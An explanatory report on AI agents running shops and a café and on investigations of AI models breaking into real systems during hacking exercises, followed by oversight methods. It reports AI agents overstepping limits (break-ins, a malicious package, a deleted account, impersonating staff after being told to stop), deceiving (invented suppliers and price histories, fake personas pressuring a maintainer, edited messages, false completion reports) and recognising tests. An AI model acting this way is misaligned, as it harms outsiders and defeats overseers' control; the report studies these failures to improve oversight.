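In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes because its full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so that part of the trial was simulated.

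Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop had lost money. The steepest loss came from metal cubes, which Claudius priced without checking what they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

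Claudius also invented facts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode. Claudius had been told some false things about its set-up, for instance that it was using email when it was using Slack, but nobody tested whether that mattered.

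Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests such as Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one, and refused to supply harmful items.

### Project Vend: the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a healthier business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with negative profit margins had largely disappeared. Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic had changed its instructions and tools during the same period, so it isn't clear exactly how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

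The evidence for the procedures is clearer. Anthropic counts forcing Claudius to follow them among its most effective changes. The agent had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer but more realistic. Its stock list now showed what each item had cost, which directly addressed the problem of selling cubes at a loss. It also got a database of customers and orders, a way to set reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. None of these changes requires a smarter model, though a smarter one may use them better.

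The newer models probably helped as well, but the report doesn't isolate their effect. Isolating it would require running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones. Part of the improvement also came from customers growing tired of pressing for discounts, and from Andon Labs buying a laser engraver, which made it easier to profit from metal cubes.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped little. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive.

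Claudius was still eager to please after all these changes. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered that person a security job at $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire. Anthropic blames the models' training to be helpful, which is plausible but untested. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then tried the system in their newsroom. It started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in what Futurism calls financial ruin. The shop's better results therefore depended partly on customers who had stopped trying to exploit it.

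### The simulated year of Vending-Bench 2

A simulation can test every model on the same business several times. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI, the agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The table gives averages over five or six runs, from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

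| Model | Average final balance, September 2026 (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The choice of model therefore makes a difference of thousands of dollars, although small gaps mean little. For example, Opus 5's lead over Opus 5.5 is smaller than the margin on Opus 5's average, which is about $2,100 either way. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result, but this estimate doesn't come from people running the simulated machine.

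A high balance also doesn't prove good management. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might sue or stop delivering.

Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the Remote Labor Index, came only twelfth in a simulated year of running a vending machine. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, says that the model recognised the test and recalled from the published paper how the simulation sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicion may have caused the small orders and weak bargaining, but the report doesn't establish that. Either way, a model's score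 in a business it believes to be fake may not predict how it would run a real one.

### The San Francisco shop

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market, run by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. However, an agent's own account is weak evidence of its independence, and Andon Labs formally employs the workers and reviews any dismissal.

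Luna failed to schedule staff for opening day (SFist, 2026). Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) soon described its surplus stock. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the agent forecast a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely. The shop still had not made a profit by August, so the forecast was too optimistic, like most of the forecasts of success and token use in controlled experiments. In September a reporter described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

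The best-documented mistake concerns a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

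Luna forgot the policy but could find it when told to look, so a scheduled reminder might have been enough. Forgetting doesn't explain everything, though, because Luna had noticed the lateness and responded with warnings and extra training for months. Luna may also have been too lenient, as human managers can be.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent named Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Much of the preparation went smoothly. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona made a list of tasks from the lease, including food registration and a $13,000 deposit with a deadline, and advertised for staff within days. About 30 people, some with doctorates, applied for one barista job, and Mona chose someone with four years' experience making coffee. It also arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts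 with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away.

Daily purchasing went much worse. The agent, Mona, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of workers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the café to have any sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that Mona completely forgets past orders once they leave its context window, but Landymore calls this explanation speculation.

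Forgetting would explain why an agent buys the same thing again. In one 48-hour period, Mona placed ten orders with a single supplier and wasted $106 on delivery fees. Forgetting explains less well why the agent bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. There is also some evidence against blaming the context window for failures in general. In *Vending-Bench*, the first version of the simulation, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found no clear link between an agent's failures and when its context window filled up. Their models were older and the business was simpler, so Hanna Petersson may still be right about the gloves. Making the agent read an ordinary stock list before each order would be a simple way to test whether forgetting is the cause.

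Mona made other mistakes because it lacked local knowledge. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Its physical absence also caused problems. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), the first application for outdoor seating included the agent's sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back. The agent also booked a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery, although the driver had no key or code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A human manager working from home could have made the same mistake, but would probably have known that the café was locked then.

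Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same thing under another employee's name. The limits described above don't explain this behavior. It is misalignment, since the agent knowingly used a method its operators had forbidden.

Willison objects that suppliers and police officers never agreed to take part in the experiment. When Mona made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison argues that a person should approve any message that affects outsiders. This would protect them, but it would also hide some of the failures the trial is meant to reveal.

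By June, the café had 18,486 of its original 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) left, a 93.8% drop that includes setup costs. By then, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare the two models. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that, as far as a barista could tell, the new version checked the stock down to the box. But when the reporter visited, it still hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. One visit isn't enough to tell which model managed better, especially since GPT-5.5 took over a café that was already running.

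Business was still poor in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the tokens for running the agent cost at least as much as the café took in. The computing bill isn't the only obstacle to profit. Ten customers spending $8 each would bring in $80, which wouldn't cover a barista's wages for the day even if the model were free.

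### Whether people would do better

Andon Labs is more positive about the machine in Anthropic's office. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes its co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying in June 2026, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." This seems to conflict with the company's $63,000 estimate for a strong human strategy in the simulation. Both could be true, because a small office machine may leave little room to improve on a decent performance, while the simulated year rewards hard bargaining. But Petersson offered no comparison with a human manager, and the company has an interest in the agents' success.

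Petersson did not make the same claim about the shop or the café. He said agents do better in simpler operations, and that a human boss would probably have dismissed the late worker much sooner. The café did pass an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, which suggests its agent could meet at least some of an employer's formal duties.

Before a conference, about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked a purchasing agent called Vendo to buy supplies. It refused to buy firearms and recognized that a letter supposedly from the hotel was forged. But as the requests accumulated, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Better memory would not have fixed the false records, because it would have stored the same errors.

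The shop's and café's losses are also hard to blame on AI alone. The founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, and Andon Labs says the café is not a commercial venture. Cafés run by people can lose money too. No human manager has tried to run this one with the same budget, so it is unclear whether a good manager could have attracted more customers or whether the street had too few.

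## Investigations of real incidents

Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that the vending machine business it ran was simulated, but earlier in 2026 other Claude models had mistaken real computer systems for simulated ones. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which these models broke into real systems during security exercises that should have run entirely offline. The company had kept transcripts of the models' actions and of the reasoning they wrote before acting. Its researchers could therefore return to a decision, change one fact and see whether the model would decide differently, which is rarely possible after a business trial.

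### The four break-ins

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its generally available products.

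During an exercise, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a harmful software package on a public site that programmers use to install code. The package targeted an imaginary company, but 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked login details, which the model used to open a firm's database.

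In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated company's system.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it then broke into a stranger's machine. Anthropic has examined this incident only briefly.

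### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

The company's first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". ("Harness" is another word for the scaffold around a model.) This view was reasonable because the instructions were false, security exercises often contain realistic details, and attacking a system was the task. The models' written reasoning also mostly described the systems they found as parts of the exercise, and the research model stopped once it recognized a real company. On this account, the models had acted sensibly on a false belief, although Anthropic already thought that Mythos 5 had gone too far.

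A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems. The models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the misleading set-up had contributed, and it had not yet worked out what the models believed.

Anthropic published the full assessment on 9 September and called the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It said that it should not have made strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements about them. Its researchers had since tested those statements in four ways.

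### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was simulated, and never seriously reconsidered. It decided this partly because it didn't recognize some genuine security certificates and partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Other models have also mistaken a correct date for a sign that something was fake, as in the experiments on outdated beliefs.

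The researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled new evidence as real after 1% of its actions. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% of them, and had ignored the question of whether it was real after the rest.

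This gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because the fresh copies had not read that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions should need more evidence to change its mind, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose it initially assigns a 1% chance to the internet being real, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent observations would raise that chance to 56% and ten would raise it to 91%, while Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions.

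The observations weren't fully independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would explain all of them. But building such a replica would be an enormous job, so a model that relies on this explanation ought to test it, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The evidence that the internet was real grew throughout, so an unbiased reader should have acknowledged the possibility more often over time.

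The answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. When the question came with a promise that the reply would stay private, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. After the software summarized the model's work a second time to save space, the rate rose from near zero to about 40%.

When Mythos 5 did write that real harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It retracted the statement in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that the target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%, although it had received no new information.

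### Changing the evidence and running the model again

In one test, the researchers returned to a point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, edited what it had seen to include signs that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which the model noted in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

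Next they inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. Without this confirmation, a serious possibility of harm had not stopped it.

Reminders worked only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message restating the limits of the task. It stopped 55% of the time when the message came one turn earlier, and 40% when it came three turns earlier, even though the message was still in its context window. The researchers call this momentum and found the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied closely.

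### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written explanations. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated during 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool's explanations described something real. For some of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the explanations described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

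This is weak evidence, as the researchers stress. The tool sometimes invents things, and a model writing an argument for carrying on may produce that description simply because it fits the text. The main evidence for biased reasoning is therefore the other three tests, in which the model's stated views changed with its situation even though the evidence stayed the same.

### Three models compared

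The three incidents that Anthropic studied closely look alike from outside, but different information would have stopped each model.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated view of its target | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Effort to check | No systematic test | Long tests, wrongly interpreted | Almost never questioned its permission |
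| Information with little or no effect | Strong signs that the internet was real | The name of a real company, in most reruns | A record showing that the company was real |
| Information that stopped it | A plain statement that the system was not simulated | The same conclusion written into its own reasoning | A note forbidding access |

The research model wrote about 50,000 tokens while testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was simulated. Some evidence pointed to a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But the model counted only 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

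The reruns suggest that the research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had treated as an encouraging sign in July, was more like luck. When rerun from the point where it had recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But if the same bias affected every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

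Giving the research model a way to quit made a large difference. When the researchers gave it a command for ending a broken task and told it that there was no penalty for using it, the model always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. Part of the recklessness therefore came from having a task that the model could neither finish nor leave, as was also the case for the early Opus 4.6.

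Opus 4.7 recognized most clearly that its target was a real company. When asked at various points, it said so 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. It based the claim of permission on the company's name and on being able to reach the website. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission, it always acknowledged that it had none.

Opus 4.7 had misjudged what it was permitted to do, and information about permission corrected the mistake. When given proof that the company was real, it still engaged with the website in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

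### The British incident

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues instead that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations, since a single company built all four exercises. A correct configuration would have prevented the break-ins, but an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that the supply chain can't be the whole explanation.

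AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026, deliberately giving the agents internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions.

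This agent also did things Anthropic had not found in its own four incidents. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. An agent in the same exercise left public notes offering to work with others.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own tests. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the harmful code, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once the summary included about four of them, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. But with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued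 in three of 25 runs.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that a plain statement always stopped the original plan. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the last result the model had read, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary, and Anthropic's reminders became less effective within a few turns. AISI also restarted the model much later in its plan.

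Järviniemi and colleagues tested six other models, and five of them also often carried on even when they would have said, if asked, that real people would suffer. Overseers therefore can't treat an agent's good answers to questions about harm as reliable evidence of how it will act. In experiments on expired memories, models similarly acted on facts that they could identify as outdated.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, and AISI is also sharing transcripts of its incidents with METR. As of early December 2026, METR appears to have published no findings on either set of incidents. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) used only Anthropic's August risk report, so it can't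 confirm or refute the September assessment. For now, AISI's experiments are the best outside check, and they support Anthropic's diagnosis of Mythos 5.

### Honest and convenient mistakes

Investigators can't tell an honest mistake from a convenient one by reading a single transcript, because the agent states the same false belief in both cases. The two differ in what the agent would have concluded or done in other circumstances.

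An honest reasoner should make errors in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that he must be simulated because his project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they observed favored the conclusion that he was simulated, and so favored continuing. This is somewhat weaker evidence of biased reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so a model arguing for that conclusion would have had plenty of valid evidence and less need for bad arguments.

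A habit learned in training could also produce errors in one direction. Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption would be wrong but not self-serving. However, this habit should also have affected the fresh copies, which had the same training and still judged most of the evidence to be real. Something about working on the task for so long must have added to the bias.

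An agent's response to correction is more revealing. If a false belief leads an agent to do harm, correcting the belief should stop the harm. This was largely true of Opus 4.7, whose mistake looks honest but careless. It was much less true of Mythos 5, which kept acting at the same rate after its stated belief had shifted, so the false belief can't fully explain what it did.

Acting on an honest belief can still be reckless, just as firing a gun that is "probably" unloaded is reckless even if it turns out to be empty. The rule for when to recheck an old fact applies here too. Mythos 5 estimated that it had a 5% chance of attacking strangers, and it would have lost little by asking the operator or stopping.

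Models can behave this way without planning to deceive anyone. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to avoid oversight. AISI's researchers think the bias probably comes from a drive to complete tasks, though they call their evidence for this indirect.

### Causes and newer models

Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it identified a likely contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded only accepting failure. Anthropic chose the version trained without these tasks because employees found it much more usable, but the company now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later test, a version trained on a wider set of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

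Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the exercise as a simulation in which an automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every one of these runs, the model had said, this time correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Mythos 5 also misbehaved outside hacking exercises. In ordinary programming and data tasks, it tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

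In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognizing the test. Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

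The models also gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, so with more skill or better luck it might have attacked more often.

### Waymo's freeway closure

Driverless taxis have a large record of ordinary work, which the break-ins lack. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports an analysis by Waymo of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

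In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

Both the crash figures and the ban can be justified. The closure caused no injuries, so it wouldn't appear in the crash statistics, and an average over millions of routine miles is weak evidence about rare road layouts. Human drivers also make mistakes near roadworks, but they make them one at a time, whereas cars that share software can all misread the same situation, as copies of KataGo would all lose to the same trap. Although Waymo produced the crash figures itself, they still matter for the wider question of whether its cars save lives.

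### A false tip to the police

The break-ins involved some of Anthropic's strongest models in hacking exercises, but a smaller model caused trouble with much less skill. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Detecting and reporting the incident took about two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

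In October, Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The impact of one spam message can fairly be called minimal, but that outcome depended on the police site's filter rather than on anything the model did. A more believable tip could have taken up detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

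### The Minab school strike

The deadliest case has the least settled explanation. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

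Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the press reports are right, the Minab strike was based on outdated information about what the building was. But outdated intelligence can also mislead people who aren't using AI. To assign responsibility, investigators would have to establish how old the information was, whether the software or a person selected the target, who received the warnings and how long the reviewers had. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people may have been reviewing targets at once, so this average doesn't show that any single review was rushed, but it does make it urgent to find out how long reviewers had. Until official findings appear, the strike is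 not sound evidence for any particular kind of AI failure.

### Missing rates and unnoticed cases

Anthropic and AISI counted all the runs they reviewed, so their reports allow a rough estimate of how often agents overstepped in those exercises. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's exercise, or about one in five. The second rate is almost 5,000 times the first, although both sets of runs included Mythos 5.

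The comparison is unfair because Anthropic's total covers many models and exercises in which an agent merely could have reached the internet, while AISI ran one hard exercise with the connection open. AISI's figure is also uncertain. If its runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 could be between about 11% and 35%. But the runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. Neither figure estimates how often an agent would do such things in ordinary office work.

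Other break-ins may have gone unnoticed. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the break-ins. AISI discovered its incident because of unusual network traffic and then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) said in August that a first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

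Anthropic's July review had overlooked a group of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these turned out to contain the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the scan detected only half of such incidents, it would have had a one in 16 chance of finding all four, so its detection rate was probably higher. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and the scan might be worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of failure.

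A search also covers only the kinds of incidents that investigators choose to look for. Investigators looking for incidents as serious as a break-in would have had little reason to report a spam message sent to the police. All these searches also depended on saved transcripts, which a business that uses an agent may not keep.

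## Oversight of an agent while it works

Nobody can read every step an agent takes over hours of work. To prevent a failure rather than investigate it after the damage is done, an overseer has to decide in advance which actions need a person's attention.

### When an agent should ask

The rule for rechecking an old fact also applies to asking a person for a review. If the reviewer always catches a failure in time, a review is worthwhile when

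p × L > c,

where p is now the chance that the action will fail, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a failure would cost $10,000 and a review costs $1,000. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. An agent that puts the chance at 5% expects to lose $500, so it goes ahead. If the true chance is 30%, the expected loss is $3,000, and it should have asked.

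An overconfident agent skips reviews it needs, so its own confidence can't be the only trigger for a review. An operator with enough records of similar work can replace the agent's 5% estimate with the actual failure rate of such actions. The operator can also set triggers that don't depend on confidence, such as the size of a payment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, also recommends human approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

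Reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch a share d of failures, the condition becomes d × p × L > c. With a 30% chance of failure, the $1,000 review is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than a third of failures.

An agent can help its overseers by asking when it is unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

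*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gives a reason for that caution. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. The agents often asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act independently, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, so asking often did not mean they would ask when it mattered.

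A sensible rule is to allow an extra review when an agent is unsure, but not to cancel a review because the agent is confident. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries similarly recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

### Matching the remedy to the error

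Outside checks reduce overconfidence but don't remove it. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of failed tasks at least a 70% chance of success. Reviewers told to look for bugs gave 45% of them that high a chance, so an operator using 70% as the cutoff would still have accepted nearly half of the failures. Taking the lower of two estimates, one made before the work and one after, also helped, reducing calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5, but telling reviewers to look for bugs worked better. A monitor, a separate program or model that reviews the agent's actions, can also accept the agent's mistaken reasoning.

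The most useful checks examine the result instead of the agent's account of it. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Opening the file or querying the database would expose many of these false claims.

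An agent can avoid acting on stale beliefs by rereading the current state just before it acts. This nearly eliminated wrong-target actions in the experiment with simulated payment and messaging apps. Some companies now build such checks into their software. Before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved work, an automated check looks at the current state of the project. Cyber Sierra found that its agent for filling in security questionnaires relied on expired documents. The company labelled each document with its version and expiry date so that software could filter out the old ones. IMDA describes this fix but gives no error rates from before and after it.

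If a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker may be able to use one that should no longer apply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend checking authorisation at every request.

Resource errors call for hard limits on money and time. Agents can save some money by ending runs they judge hopeless, but they notice failure late, so something outside the agent has to enforce the limit. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware that the agent doesn't control blocks anything above it. Even a simple instruction may need a limit. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop.

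Because an agent's costs vary widely between runs of the same task, a spending limit set at the average would stop many runs that were going to succeed. An operator could instead set the limit at a level that 95% of past successful runs stayed below. The agent also needs a safe way to stop, since a limit might otherwise halt it halfway through moving customer records to a new database. Spending limits do little to prevent damage, because a command that deletes a database costs almost nothing to run.

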